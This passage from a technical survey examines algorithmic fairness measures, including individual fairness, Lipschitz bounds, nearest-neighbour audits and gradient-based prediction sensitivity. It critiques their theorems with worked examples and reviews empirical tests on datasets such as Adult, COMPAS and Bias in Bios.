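If the groups have different sizes, the same argument works with fractions of people. Dwork and colleagues prove this result for L = 1. They also show that if no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair model produces a gap equal to the limit.

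Suppose everyone in Group A has 15 years of experience, everyone in Group B has 5, and the score is 0.05 times the number of years. The Lipschitz constant is 0.05 and the earth mover's distance is 10, so the gap between the groups' mean scores can be at most 0.5. The model reaches this limit, with means of 0.75 and 0.25. It is very smooth, since a one-month error in someone's record changes their score by about 0.004, but it treats the two groups very unequally. Smoothing the ten-year cutoff gives almost the same result, with scores of about 0.73 and 0.27.

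A threshold can greatly widen the gap between groups. If everyone in Group A has 10.2 years of experience and everyone in Group B has 9.8, the earth mover's distance is only 0.4 and the scores are 0.51 and 0.49. An employer who accepts everyone above 0.5 would hire all of Group A and none of Group B. The formula limits the gap in selection rates only if the employer uses a lottery in which each applicant's score is their chance of being hired.

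The argument works for any two sets of people, including the qualified members of each group. If those two sets are close together under the metric, they must also have similar chances in a lottery, which is half of what equalized odds requires. But an auditor would need to know who is qualified. *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) proves that, under suitable conditions, the Lipschitz constant also limits accumulated prediction sensitivity, a gradient-based fairness measure.

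Dwork and colleagues give an example of how someone could exploit a large distance between groups. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 belong to a minority, and a metric related to credit scores divides the population into two clusters. The low-credit cluster contains 90 minority members and 90 other people, and the high-credit cluster contains the rest. Because the clusters are far apart, individual fairness allows a lender to show them different advertisements. A lender who wants to avoid the minority can show the low-credit cluster an off-putting one, which drives away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else.

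They suggest two ways to obtain demographic parity in such cases. One is to require parity and keep the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relax it between groups. The other is to change the metric so that the groups are closer together, for instance by treating the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of the other group. Some defenders of affirmative action would say the new metric is also more accurate, because the original one misses potential that people had no chance to develop.

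### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, makes this second approach into a general argument. Binns imagines an employer who adjusts a hiring model to stop it from favouring men. A man who misses out on an interview then points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. This looks like a clash between individual fairness and group fairness, but Binns argues that the disagreement is really about why the groups differ. Each explanation has a matching criterion of both types:

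| Assumed cause of the gap between groups | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric based on unadjusted records | Calibration across groups |
| Unjust social structures | Metric adjusted for group membership | Demographic parity |

For example, a college that blames discrimination for one group's lower scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, can add points to those scores, as the university in Fleisher's example does. This is still individual fairness, but it conflicts with calibration instead of demographic parity. In the example with 15 and 5 years of experience, an employer who blames the whole gap on past exclusion could credit everyone in Group B with ten more years. The earth mover's distance then falls to zero, so individual fairness requires the two groups to have equal mean scores, a requirement the original score badly violates.

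Binns is right that the choice of metric matters more than the choice between individual and group criteria. Researchers often choose a metric without discussing it. For example, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes similarity as defined by non-sensitive features, which rules out an adjusted metric. However, two criteria with the same motive can still conflict on a particular model. If the same record predicts different outcomes in two groups, calibration can require different scores for people whom an unadjusted metric treats as identical. Most gaps also have several causes, and Binns accepts that agreeing on how much each contributes is empirically and politically difficult.

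Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness treats people as individuals in a way that group fairness doesn't. Everyone with the same recorded features gets the same prediction, however different their circumstances, so each prediction is still a generalisation about a group, though a much smaller group than those used in group fairness.

Fleisher doubts that any metric could make individual fairness a definition of fairness. Besides the college that rejects everyone, Fleisher describes a tool that predicts reoffending and satisfies individual fairness. Its creators then raise everybody's risk score by the same large amount. The differences between people's scores stay the same, so the tool still satisfies individual fairness, although every defendant now looks more dangerous for no reason. On Ben-David and colleagues' comparative view, this would be an error but not unfairness.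 Fleisher had already considered a similar objection and answered that on many accounts fairness requires treatment that nobody could reasonably reject. Fleisher also argues that a definition that permits such cases is less relevant to making machine learning more ethical.

Fleisher's most original objection is that for some decisions no accurate metric exists. Two college applicants, Bridget and Claire, have the same grades and SAT scores of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320. The committee still can't decide, which seems reasonable, because 20 points don't settle how to weigh charity against science. Now let A be an ideal applicant, and let distance from A represent how far each applicant falls short. The committee's judgements imply that

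d(A, Bridget) = d(A, Claire with 1300)

d(A, Bridget) = d(A, Claire with 1320)

d(A, Claire with 1320) < d(A, Claire with 1300)

No three numbers can satisfy all of these. The argument assumes that being unable to choose between two people means placing them at exactly the same distance from the ideal, and a defender of individual fairness could reject this. The Lipschitz condition requires only an upper limit on how differently the college may treat two people, and the committee could set the same generous limit for Bridget and both versions of Claire. But a looser metric prevents less unfairness. Fleisher doesn't recommend abandoning individual fairness, and treats a clear violation as evidence that something is wrong. A pass is weaker evidence of fairness, which a failure on group criteria could outweigh.

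### Audits that use nearest neighbours

Auditors who have no agreed metric often compare each person with the people whose records are most similar. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* tests a version in which the auditor finds each person's ten nearest neighbours and averages 1 − |difference in predictions| over them, so a score of 1 means that they all got the same prediction. The address rule could score very well on this audit if addresses count heavily towards the distance, because nearly everyone's neighbours would then live on the same side of the city and get the same decision. The rule scores much worse if the auditor leaves addresses out.

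Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, measure the gap between each person's prediction and a weighted average of their neighbours' predictions. They prove that this gap is small if the Lipschitz condition holds for all nearby pairs, but a small gap doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. Someone with a prediction of 0.5, whose two equally close neighbours have 0.2 and 0.8, has a gap of zero even though their prediction differs from each neighbour's by 0.3. People with no neighbours within the chosen radius also have a gap of zero, because the method compares them only with themselves. Zhao and Ng therefore recommend reporting how many people have at least one neighbour. A person's gap can also change when other people join or leave the dataset, even if their own prediction stays the same.

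Letting each model define its own distances also causes what *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls "threshold confounding". Many audits allow predictions to differ by up to some tolerance, and some derive that tolerance from distances inside the model. Suppose two models both have a prediction gap of 0.25, but the first has more spread-out internal distances, so its tolerance is 0.3 while the second's is 0.1. The first passes and the second fails, although their predictions are equally far apart. This is a milder form of the problem that every model is fair under its own minimal metric. Ding and colleagues fix one tolerance in advance for all models, which makes the comparison consistent. However, their audit applies it to randomly drawn pairs of cases without checking whether the cases are similar.

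Even with a fixed metric and a fixed model, small errors in the data can change who counts as a neighbour. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* gives a condition that rules this out. If every record moves by at most ε, the distance between any two people changes by at most 2ε, because both records can move. A person's furthest neighbour can therefore get up to 2ε further away while the nearest non-neighbour gets up to 2ε closer. The set of neighbours is certain to stay the same if the original gap between those two distances is more than 4ε.

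The paper tests this by adding random noise to three datasets while keeping every prediction fixed. At the largest noise level, ε = 0.20, the results were:

| Dataset | People whose set of neighbours changed | Average change in audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 24% | 0.0024 |
| Bank (marketing) | 30% | 0.0015 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 49% | 0.0043 |

The scores barely moved even though the neighbourhoods were unstable. Even on the COMPAS data, noise replaced only about one in ten of a person's neighbours on average, and the new neighbour probably had a similar prediction to the old one, because the model was a logistic regression, whose predictions change smoothly. Less smooth models could give less stable results. Scoring people by their worst neighbour instead of the average also made the audit more sensitive to noise. Noise is a bigger concern for an auditor who wants to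 show a particular person which similar applicants got better treatment, because this much noise changed the list of neighbours for about half the people in the COMPAS data.

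## Prediction sensitivity and what its theorems prove

Checking individual fairness takes a similarity metric and many pairs of people. Maughan and Near wanted a measure that a computer could work out from a single prediction. Their *prediction sensitivity* is the size of the gradient, or slope, of the prediction with respect to the protected attribute:

Prediction sensitivity = |∂F(x)/∂a|

Here F is the model, x is a person's record and a is the protected attribute in that record. The slope is the rate at which the prediction changes as a changes while everything else stays fixed. If increasing a by 0.01 raises a hiring score by 0.002, the sensitivity is about 0.2. A person's recorded sex can't change by 0.01, but a neural network accepts any number as input, so the slope still exists.

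This takes little computation. Engineers train neural networks by calculating how the loss changes with each of the model's weights, and the same software can calculate how a prediction changes with each input.

The slope at one record can be low even if it is high for very similar records. Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, therefore make n copies of the record, add a little random noise to each, and take the largest slope they find:

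Smooth prediction sensitivity = max over i = 1, …, n of |∂F(x + noiseᵢ)/∂a|

Ngong and colleagues adapted this from SmoothGrad, a method for showing which pixels influenced an image classifier. SmoothGrad averages over the noisy copies, but they use the maximum because they want the worst case. They acknowledge that random copies can miss the point where the prediction changes fastest, especially when a record has many features.

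Both of these measures consider only the protected attribute. In *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, Krishna, Gupta and colleagues extend the idea to any mix of features. Their *accumulated prediction sensitivity* is

P = wᵀJv

J is a grid with a row for each class the model can choose and a column for each feature. The entry in row k and column i is |∂fₖ/∂xᵢ|, the size of the slope of class k's probability with respect to feature i. The vector w assigns weights to the classes, and v assigns weights to the features. The weights in each vector are never negative and add up to 1, so P is a weighted average of the entries in J.

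Suppose a hiring model's score has a slope of 0.03 for years of experience, 0.02 for hair length and 0.10 for gender. The model has two classes, accept and reject, whose probabilities add up to 1, so both rows of J are the same and w makes no difference. With v = (0, 0, 1), P is 0.10, which is Maughan and Near's measure. With v = (0, ½, ½), P is 0.06.

Krishna and colleagues weight all classes equally in their experiments, though they suggest that a medical classifier could give more weight to dangerous diseases. Choosing v is harder because they work with text, where the protected attribute has no column of its own. One option is to put all the weight on a list of gendered words such as "she". Another is to train a protected status model, a second model that predicts the protected attribute from the same text, and to weight each word by how sensitive that model's prediction is to it. This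 method can give weight to a word like "volleyball", which isn't gendered but might appear more often in texts about women.

Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, also use a protected status model, which they call A. They multiply the two models' slopes for each feature and add up the results:

PS(x) = sum over features i of |∂A(x)/∂xᵢ| × |∂F(x)/∂xᵢ|

A feature contributes to prediction sensitivity (PS) only if it affects both the prediction and the guess about the person's group. Training A, the model that makes this guess, requires data on people's groups, but calculating PS for a new applicant doesn't.

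### Theorem 1 and the two meanings of "independent"

Krishna and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns statistical parity, which is another name for demographic parity. According to the theorem, if a model satisfies statistical parity and v puts all its weight on the protected features, then P is zero. This would link P to one of the main group criteria. However, the paper's formal condition for parity is

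f(xₚ, xₗ) = f(xₚ′, xₗ)

where xₚ stands for the protected features and xₗ for all the others. This requires the prediction to survive an attribute flip. It doesn't mention how often the model accepts people from each group, whereas Dwork and colleagues define statistical parity as groups having the same distribution of outcomes.

The two conditions are easy to confuse because people describe both by saying that the prediction is "independent" of the attribute. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, separate the two meanings. A prediction is functionally independent of sex if the model doesn't use sex to calculate it, and statistically independent of sex if men and women get the same distribution of predictions. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, call violations of the first "causal discrimination" and violations of the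 second "group discrimination".

With the attribute-flip definition, the theorem is nearly trivial, because if changing xₚ never changes the output, the slope with respect to xₚ is zero. But the output also has to stay the same for values that nobody has, such as those between 0 and 1 for a binary attribute a. A score of 0.5 + a(1 − a) is 0.5 at both a = 0 and a = 1, so flipping the attribute never changes it, but its slope at a = 0 is 1.

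With the usual definition of demographic parity, the theorem is false, and so is its converse. Krishna and colleagues' synthetic hiring data can show both. They generate 10,000 applicants whose experience is spread evenly between 0 and 10 years. Hair length follows a bell curve with a variance of 10 and a mean of 2 for men and 10 for women.

One of their models accepts applicants whose experience and hair length add up to more than 11. The model doesn't use gender, so P for gender is zero, but it accepts about 18% of men and 82% of women. Among applicants with more than five years of experience, it accepts about 33% of men and 97% of women. If those are the qualified applicants, the model badly fails equalized odds too.

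An offset rule scores people by hair length minus 8 times gender, with men coded as 0 and women as 1. Subtracting 8 gives women's scores a mean of 2, the same as men's, and the variances were already equal, so every threshold accepts the same share of both groups. But the score's slope with respect to gender is −8, so P is well above zero.

| | Hair-length rule | Offset rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts if | experience + hair length > 11 | hair length − 8 × gender > 2 |
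| P for gender | 0 | 8 |
| Decisions flipped by changing recorded gender | 0% | about 49% |
| Men accepted | 18% | 50% |
| Women accepted | 82% | 50% |

The same things happen with real data. Begley and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it not to use sex. The new model had no functional dependence on sex, but it gave the same prediction as the old one in more than 98% of test cases, and the demographic parity gap only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. It had switched to marital status and family relationship, which are proxies for sex.

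Begley and colleagues also corrected the original model to bring it close to demographic parity. The corrected model resembles the offset rule, because the effects of sex and family relationship nearly cancel those of marital status and the other features. An auditor who wanted P to be zero for sex would prefer the retrained model, even though its gap between men and women is much larger.

Passing an attribute-flip test guarantees demographic parity in a special case. Galhotra and colleagues prove that if a tester gives equal weight to every possible combination of features, the gap between groups' acceptance rates can't exceed the share of inputs whose decision changes when the attribute changes. Equal weighting removes any correlation between the attribute and the other features. Real applicants' features are correlated with the attribute, so zero flips don't guarantee equal rates when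 a model can use proxies.

### Adding proxies with the chain rule

Krishna and colleagues know that a model can use hair length in place of gender. They suggest either treating hair length as protected too, or including its effect through the chain rule from calculus:

Effect of gender through hair length = (slope of the score with respect to hair length) × (slope of hair length with respect to gender)

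They estimate the last slope by comparing the hair lengths of men and women in the data, and get 7.98, close to the true difference in means of 8. For experience, which is unrelated to gender here, they get 0.01. (The paper prints these two numbers in the opposite order.) For an applicant at the threshold of the hair-length rule, the score's slope with respect to hair length is 0.25, so P is now about 2 instead of zero. The chain rule also gives the right answer for the offset rule if the analyst adds the direct effect of gender before taking the absolute value, because the two effects cancel (−8 + 8 = 0).

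The paper's formula is flawed, though, because it calculates the slope separately for each person, by comparing their hair length with that of everyone of the other gender. A woman with a hair length of 10 gets a slope of about 8, but a woman with a hair length of 2 gets about zero, even though they face the same hiring rule. Averaging the slopes over all applicants would fix this.

A bigger problem is that a difference in averages doesn't determine acceptance rates. Suppose men and women both have a mean hair length of 6, with a standard deviation of 1 for men and 5 for women. The average slope of hair length with respect to gender is zero, so the corrected P is also zero. But an employer who accepts everyone whose hair is longer than 11 would accept 16% of women and practically no men.

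The remedy also removes much of the reason for using P. An analyst needs to know people's genders to estimate these slopes, and with that information they could compare acceptance rates directly.

### Theorem 2 and saturation

Krishna and colleagues' Theorem 2 connects P to the Lipschitz condition from individual fairness. If a model satisfies the condition with constant L, then P is at most L. The proof has three steps:

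1. Change one feature of a record by a small amount Δ. By the Lipschitz condition, no class's probability changes by more than L × Δ.
2. Divide by Δ and let it shrink to zero. Every slope in J is therefore at most L.
3. P is a weighted average of those slopes, so it is at most L too.

This works if the condition covers every tiny change to every feature. But Dwork and colleagues point out that their fairness condition covers only real individuals, not every possible way of filling in a record. No two real people differ by 0.001 in recorded gender. A model could satisfy the condition for every pair of people in its training data and still have a very steep slope at each person's record.

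Theorem 2 also assumes that distance is calculated from the raw features with a standard formula, which puts a man and a woman with otherwise identical records a distance of 1 apart. With L = 0.5, a model could give every woman a 50-percentage-point lower chance of a job than an otherwise identical man without violating the condition. The theorem is therefore relevant to fairness only if the distance is a suitable similarity metric.

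An auditor who measures a low P cannot conclude that L is low. Krishna and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulation in which P closely follows L until L reaches about 0.1, where the constraint stops affecting the model. Their simulated model is a straight line with a single feature. Unlike most neural networks, a line has the same slope everywhere, so measuring the slope at any point gives the Lipschitz constant.

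Suppose a model's score depends only on the protected attribute:

f(a) = sigmoid(20(a − 0.5))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a score between 0 and 1. For a person with a = 1, the score is 0.99995. Flipping the attribute to 0 reduces it to 0.00005, so group membership determines the score. Yet the slope is only about 0.0009 at both a = 1 and a = 0. The curve rises almost entirely around a = 0.5, where the slope reaches 5, but nobody has a value of a between 0 and 1.

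This is called saturation, a familiar problem with using gradients to explain predictions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives an even simpler example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient method assigns x zero importance at x = 1, although x caused the whole change.

The effect of a flip is the slope added up over the entire range:

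f(1) − f(0) = ∫₀¹ f′(a) da

Prediction sensitivity measures the slope at only one end of that range. Whether smoothing helps depends on how much noise the auditor adds. In the sigmoid example, 100 copies with noise of standard deviation 0.1 would typically give a maximum slope of about 0.13, which is far more than the 0.0009 without noise but much less than the true change of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, some copies would probably land near the middle of the curve and give a slope of nearly 5, which is much too high.

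If the protected attribute has its own column, it is easier to change the value and run the model again. This gives the exact effect of flipping the attribute and takes only one extra prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give similar advice for explaining models in general in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They say gradients are reliable for tiny changes but recommend querying the model many times for larger ones. They also prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two popular methods that compare an input with a baseline, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a flexible model responds to changes in a feature.

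### Can the two-gradient measure miss unfair predictions?

Gradients are more attractive when there is no single column to flip, either because the data is text or because the concern is proxies. Maughan and colleagues designed their two-gradient measure for these cases. It is meant to approximate counterfactual fairness, which concerns how a prediction would differ if the person had belonged to another group.

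They accept that the measure can produce false positives, flagging fair predictions as unfair, because a protected status model may learn correlations that aren't causal. But they claim it will produce no false negatives as long as the protected status model "correctly captures correlations with the protected status". They also require the gradients of both models to be informative, which they expect when the gradients are smooth.

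The measure does improve on the original for the hair-length rule. If the protected status model can't see the gender column, its best estimate of the probability that an applicant is a woman is sigmoid(0.8 × (hair length − 6)). Hair length then has a nonzero slope in both models, so PS is above zero.

However, the slopes of a protected status model don't measure correlation. Maughan and colleagues allow the protected attribute to be one of that model's inputs. If gender is included in the hiring data, the most accurate protected status model copies it. Hair length adds no information once gender is known, so its slope is zero. The hiring model has a slope for hair length but none for gender, so both products are zero and PS is zero. This is a false negative, because the hiring rule accepts 18% of men and 82% of women, and it occurs even though the protected status model is always right.

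In practice, a trained network would probably give hair length some weight, and Maughan and colleagues could prevent this failure by withholding the gender column. But a strong proxy for gender can cause the same failure. If applications include a title such as "Mr" or "Ms", a protected status model would gain little accuracy from using anything else.

Saturation can also affect the protected status model. Take two applicants who are both exactly on the threshold of the hair-length rule:

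| | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hair length | 6 | 10 |
| Years of experience | 5 | 1 |
| Estimated chance of being a woman | 50% | 96% |
| Slope of the protected status model | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Slope of the hiring model | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| PS | 0.05 | 0.0075 |

The hiring model relies on hair length equally in both cases, but PS is nearly seven times lower for the applicant whose hair reveals more about her gender. If she had been a man with hair 8 units shorter, her score would have been 0.0003 instead of 0.5. A company that investigated only predictions with PS above 0.02 would miss her case. Both models are smooth curves, so ordinary smoothness doesn't prevent this. Preventing it would require the much stronger condition that the slope at a person's record represents the effect of the whole change from one group to the other.

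Krishna and colleagues' version avoids this problem because its feature weights always add up to 1. Hair length would get all the weight for both applicants, however small its slope. But the weights also add up to 1 for a text with no information about gender, and then they mostly reflect noise.

### False positives from absolute values and irrelevant features

Taking absolute values can make a fair model look unfair. Suppose belonging to Group B raises two features, p and q, by one unit each, and a hiring model's score is 0.3p − 0.3q. Perhaps p is a test that is known to favour Group B, and the employer subtracts q to correct for this. Changing someone's group changes their score by 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. If the protected status model has a slope of 0.2 for both features, then

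PS = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12

Without absolute values, the two terms would cancel, giving the correct answer of zero. PS could also flag the corrected model that Begley and colleagues trained on the Adult data, because the correction works by making some features offset others.

Dropping the absolute values would create other errors. Suppose Group B's average is 2 units higher on p and 1 unit higher on q, and p has a variance of 2 while q has a variance of 1. If both features follow bell curves and are unrelated within each group, the best protected status model has the same slope for each, because p's difference and variance are both twice q's. The terms would again cancel, although Group B's average score is now 0.3 higher.

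A protected status model can even have a large slope for a feature that is unrelated to the protected attribute. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) prove this for classifiers in general in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The feature can be a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the target on its own but helps to remove noise from another feature.

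For example, suppose an airline records each passenger's combined weight with luggage and the weight of the luggage alone. Even if luggage weight is unrelated to gender, the best way to guess a passenger's gender is to subtract it from the total, which leaves body weight. The protected status model therefore responds strongly to luggage weight. If the airline's pricing model charges only by luggage weight, PS will be high, although men and women with the same luggage pay the same price and neither group tends to bring more. Maughan and colleagues expected false positives from correlations that aren't causal, but this one occurs without any correlation between luggage weight and gender.

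In related work, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) report in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that estimating the protected attribute and then correcting each prediction as if the estimate were true generally fails to achieve demographic parity.

### Who can calculate the scores and compare them

All four measures require access to the model's internal calculations, known as white-box access. Maughan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their measure unsuitable for journalists and other outsiders who want to investigate a company's system. An attribute flip requires only the ability to submit applications and see the results. The measures also don't work for models without useful gradients, such as decision trees, whose scores jump at some points and are flat everywhere else.

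Scores from different models are hard to compare. Maughan and Near point out that a sensitivity of 0.1 might be low in a model where other features have sensitivities of 10, and very high in another. Krishna and colleagues recommend comparing only models that have the same input features and the same classes.

Even then, models that make the same decisions can differ in prediction sensitivity. Suppose two models calculate the same number s for each applicant, but one outputs sigmoid(s) as its score and the other outputs sigmoid(20s). Both accept everyone with a score above 0.5, so they make the same decisions and are equally fair by any criterion based on decisions. The second model's slopes are 20 times larger for applicants on the threshold, but the first model's are millions of times larger for applicants with s = 1. Either model could look fairer, depending on which applicants the auditor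 samples.

The units also matter when v covers several features, because recording hair length in metres instead of centimetres multiplies its slope by 100. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested methods that score how much each part of an input influences a prediction. In hate speech detection, it found that these methods could identify biased predictions but were not reliable for choosing fair models.

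Maughan and colleagues mostly avoid comparing models. They suggest that a company use the average PS on a test set as a baseline and raise an alarm when a new prediction's PS is much higher. This could find people whom a model treats unusually. But if a linear score deducts the same amount from every woman, its slope with respect to gender is the same for everyone, so no prediction stands out. Maughan and colleagues also want the baseline itself to be low, which ought to catch such a model, but they don't give a way to decide what counts as low.

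## How well prediction sensitivity has tracked fairness in tests

Most of the failures above come from models designed to make prediction sensitivity look bad. Models trained on real data might behave better, so researchers have tested whether sensitivity tracks fairness in practice. Nobody has a list of which predictions are unfair, so every test needs a stand-in. Three early studies used group metrics, people's opinions and a second model.

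### Group metrics as the reference

Maughan and Near trained a small neural network on the Adult income data and calculated two group metrics for gender. The gap in the rate of favourable predictions between women and men was −0.04, and the ratio of the two rates (disparate impact) was 0.53. If they calculated both metrics in the usual way, the network predicted a high income for only about 8.5% of men and 4.5% of women, although about 24% of the people in the dataset have a high income.

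Maughan and Near wanted to build a "fairness monitor" to raise an alarm when a prediction's sensitivity to gender exceeded a threshold. To test the idea, they discarded every prediction above the threshold and recalculated two group fairness metrics on the rest. Both improved as they lowered the threshold, which they took as a sign that sensitivity may be "well-aligned" with group fairness.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because sensitivity also depends on how certain the model is. Networks like this one usually apply a sigmoid function to an internal total to get the score p. The slope of the score is then

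slope of the score = p(1 − p) × slope of the total

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 but only 0.0475 for a score of 0.05 or 0.95. If the total is a simple weighted sum of the features, as in logistic regression, its slope with respect to gender is the same for everyone. In that case, discarding the most gender-sensitive predictions is the same as discarding the least certain ones. A monitor that measured sensitivity to age could discard the same predictions.

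Suppose a logistic regression scores 100 men and 100 women, and a score above 0.5 counts as favourable:

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 70 | 85 |

The model favours 30% of men and 15% of women, so the disparate impact is 0.5. Discarding everyone with a score of 0.60 leaves favourable predictions for 10 of 80 men and 10 of 95 women, which raises the disparate impact to 0.84. The monitor discards 25 favourable predictions, 20 of them for men, without showing that they were unfair. It keeps every unfavourable prediction, including any that were unfair to women. The ratio would rise in the same way if the model gave women a small bonus for their gender, because sensitivity ignores the direction of the effect. Discarding uncertain predictions can also make the ratio worse. If 20 men and 5 women scored 0.95, and 10 men and 10 women scored 0.60,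 the ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, so its slopes could still contain some information about gender. Maughan and Near don't show this, because they don't report how their monitor compares with one that discards the same number of predictions, choosing those closest to 0.5. The disparate impact ratio may also have been unreliable, since so few people got a favourable prediction to begin with. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) bases its main conclusions on differences between rates because disparate impact is unstable when a group has few favourable predictions.

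The relationship feature, which has values such as "husband" and "wife", had a higher average sensitivity than gender or any other feature. Maughan and Near suggest it may act as a proxy for gender. Their monitor used only the slope for the gender column, so it would have missed any unfairness that came through relationship. *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021) argues that zero importance for a protected attribute "might even be alarming", because many methods for making models fairer use the attribute explicitly.

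Maughan and Near call their results preliminary. They tested one model on one dataset and didn't measure how the monitor affected accuracy. They also think it is impossible to formalise a ground truth about whether a single prediction is fair.

### People's judgement as the reference

In *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, Krishna and colleagues asked people to judge fairness instead. They trained one classifier to guess which of 28 occupations a person has from a short biography (the Bias in Bios dataset), and another to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages (Jigsaw Toxicity). Some of these researchers had previously tried robustness training on the same datasets.

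The researchers took 900 misclassified texts from each dataset and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to say whether each prediction looked biased. At least three workers judged each text, and the majority decided. The workers found about 55% of the predictions biased for Bias in Bios and about 50% for Jigsaw.

Krishna and colleagues then correlated these judgements with six measures. One, a gender swap, replaces words like "she" with "he" and adds up the changes in the predicted probabilities. The other five were versions of accumulated prediction sensitivity, a weighted average of the prediction's slopes, and each version weighted the words differently. Some also multiplied the weights by the word vectors, the numbers that represent each word inside the classifier.

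| Measure | Correlation, Bias in Bios | Correlation, Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 0.206 | 0.117 |
| Gender swap | 0.326 | 0.214 |
| List of gendered words | 0.340 | 0.227 |
| List of gendered words, with word vectors | 0.363 | 0.295 |
| Protected status model | 0.397 | 0.358 |
| Protected status model, with word vectors | 0.441 | 0.374 |

The uniform version, in the first row, matters most for whether robustness can stand in for fairness because it is the closest of the six to a plain robustness measure. It gives every word the same weight, so it measures how strongly the prediction responds to small changes anywhere in the text. It tracked judged bias worst on both datasets. A straight-line relationship with its scores accounts for about 4% and 1% of the variation in judged bias (the squared correlations), compared with 19% and 14% for the best version. Switching from uniform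 weights to a protected status model raised the correlation from 0.206 to 0.397 on Bias in Bios. The slopes were the same, so the whole improvement came from information about which words are related to gender.

That information has to be good. When Krishna and colleagues halved the number of female examples in the protected status model's training data, it recognised about 18% fewer of the women, and the best correlation on Bias in Bios fell from 0.441 to 0.259, below the gender swap's. Using a protected status model from the other dataset worked about as well as the word list with word vectors on Bias in Bios, with a correlation of 0.365, but worse on Jigsaw, with 0.238. Krishna and colleagues recommend using a word list if a good protected status model isn't available.

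The human judgements are also an unreliable reference. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the workers' agreement was 0.43 for Bias in Bios and 0.47 for Jigsaw. This noise would tend to lower the correlation for every measure, so the real relationships may be somewhat stronger than those in the table.

A bigger problem is that the workers saw only a text and a prediction, not what the classifier would have predicted for someone of another gender. Krishna and colleagues gave them, as one example of bias, a biography of Mary, who has 25 years of experience in data analytics, with the predicted occupation "nurse". The error fits a stereotype, but the classifier might have made the same error about a man. The gender swap tests this directly, at least for explicitly gendered words, and its correlation with the workers' judgements was only 0.326. The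 swap may have missed subtler cues, or the workers may have seen bias in errors that had nothing to do with gender. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

People's standards of fairness can also depend on what information they see. Ashktorab, Dugan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, found that machine-learning practitioners judged different models to be fair depending on whether they saw group or individual fairness metrics.

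The choice of texts also limits the result. A sample of errors would never include a woman whom the classifier correctly labels as a nurse only because her biography says "she". Krishna and colleagues recommend their measure for comparing models, but they tested it on individual predictions from one classifier per dataset. They didn't check whether a classifier with a lower average score has more similar true positive rates for men and women.

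### A second model as the reference

To test their two-gradient measure, Maughan and colleagues trained one model on the Adult or COMPAS data and a second on the same data plus a copy of each person's record with the sex or race flipped and the outcome unchanged. They counted it as a possible failure of counterfactual fairness when the two models gave someone different predictions.

They scored the measure by its area under the curve. This is the chance that a random person on whom the models disagree has a higher sensitivity than a random person on whom they agree, so guessing would give 50%. These are averages over 30 runs on the original test data, where an epoch is one pass through the training data:

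| Dataset and attribute | After 10 epochs | After 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 57.4% | 69.8% |
| Adult, race | 57.5% | 66.7% |
| COMPAS, sex | 77.7% | 76.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 79.2% | 74.8% |

Adding flipped copies to the test data changed these figures by less than three points, and the highest was then 79.4%.

These scores are better than guessing, but 70% is not very good for an alarm. If sensitivities followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm that flagged 10% of the people on whom the models agree would flag only about 30% of those on whom they disagree. If the models disagreed about 50 people in 1,000, the alarm would correctly flag about 15 people and wrongly flag about 95.

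It is also unclear how often a disagreement means that a prediction was unfair. The flipped copies remove the link between recorded sex and income, so the second model has little reason to use recorded sex. But the copies keep all the other features that may be related to a person's original sex, such as job category. The second model can therefore discriminate through proxies, and if both models do this, they may agree and the test will treat the prediction as fair. Maughan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that sensitivity may sometimes have been right when the reference was wrong. However, the second models did much better than the originals on group metrics, which gives some support for using them as the reference.

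The study has no baseline for disagreements unrelated to fairness. Training a neural network involves randomness, so two networks trained on identical data will usually disagree about some borderline people. One might give a person 0.51 and the other 0.49. Borderline people also have the largest values of p(1 − p), so they tend to have high sensitivity. The measure could therefore predict disagreements even if the difference between the two models had nothing to do with sex or race.

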